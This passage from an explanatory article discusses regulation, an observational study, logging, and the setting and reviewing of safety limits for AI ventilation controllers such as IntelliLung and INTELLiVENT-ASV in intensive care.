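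The EU's AI Act adds requirements for learned controllers. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The manufacturer must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably applies to IntelliLung but not to INTELLiVENT-ASV. The original deadline for AI in regulated products was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

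### IntelliLung's clinical study

IntelliLung has reached the bedside in an observational study, which does not assign anyone to treatment by the system. The study began in May 2025, aims to enrol 530 adults and should finish in December 2027, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial registry entry, updated in April 2026. At that time, Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, while Genoa and Madrid had not yet started. The study includes patients with and without ARDS and some on external lung support, but excludes anyone on a closed-loop mode.

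The main outcome is the share of the system's running time during which the staff's settings match its recommendations. A high figure would show that the advice resembles ordinary care, but a program that always recommended the current settings would also score close to 100%, because clinicians leave most settings alone from one hour to the next. The hours in which staff changed a setting, or the system recommended a change, are more informative.

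Low agreement would be just as hard to interpret, because the system is supposed to improve on usual care. Finding out whether following the advice helps will take a randomised trial.

### Recording and changing the limits

INTELLiVENT-ASV stores data for each breath, including PEEP, oxygen, the target tidal volume, the PEEP limit and whether each controller was on. The memory holds at least 10 days of data, so a hospital that wants to review a longer stay has to export the data in time. The AI Act, by comparison, requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

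A learned controller's log should also contain each proposal as it was before any limit changed it. If the log shows only that PEEP was 20, a reviewer can't tell whether the controller proposed 20 or proposed 35 and a limit reduced it. Each entry should also include any limit that changed the proposal, the age of the inputs, the software version and the clinician's response. In the 20-patient unit, if limits changed 2% of the 480 daily recommendations, a reviewer would have about 10 cases a day to read.

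When a limit often changes the controller's proposals, the clinicians' own choices help show whether the limit or the controller is wrong. Suppose a PEEP ceiling of 15 cmH2O lowered 50 proposals in a month. If clinicians went above 15 themselves in 40 of those cases, the ceiling is probably too low for the unit's patients. If they stayed near 10 in most of them, the ceiling worked as intended and the controller needs correcting. Reviewers should also read cases in which no limit changed the proposal but a clinician rejected it, because these may reveal a limit that is too loose.

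Who can change a limit should depend on how many patients the change affects. A physician can adjust one patient's ceiling within the manufacturer's range, as INTELLiVENT-ASV allows for PEEP, and the new ceiling should expire when that patient leaves. A unit's senior staff need to agree on any change to its default. Widening the range built into the software changes the device itself and may require a new regulatory review. In the United States, a manufacturer of AI software can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to authorise specific changes in advance.

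Before a new limit takes effect, developers should repeat the corner tests and run the logged proposals through the limit to see how many it would have changed. If the new limit is a tighter ceiling, some patients' settings may already exceed it when it takes effect. The software should list these patients for a physician and leave their settings unchanged until the physician has decided on each one.
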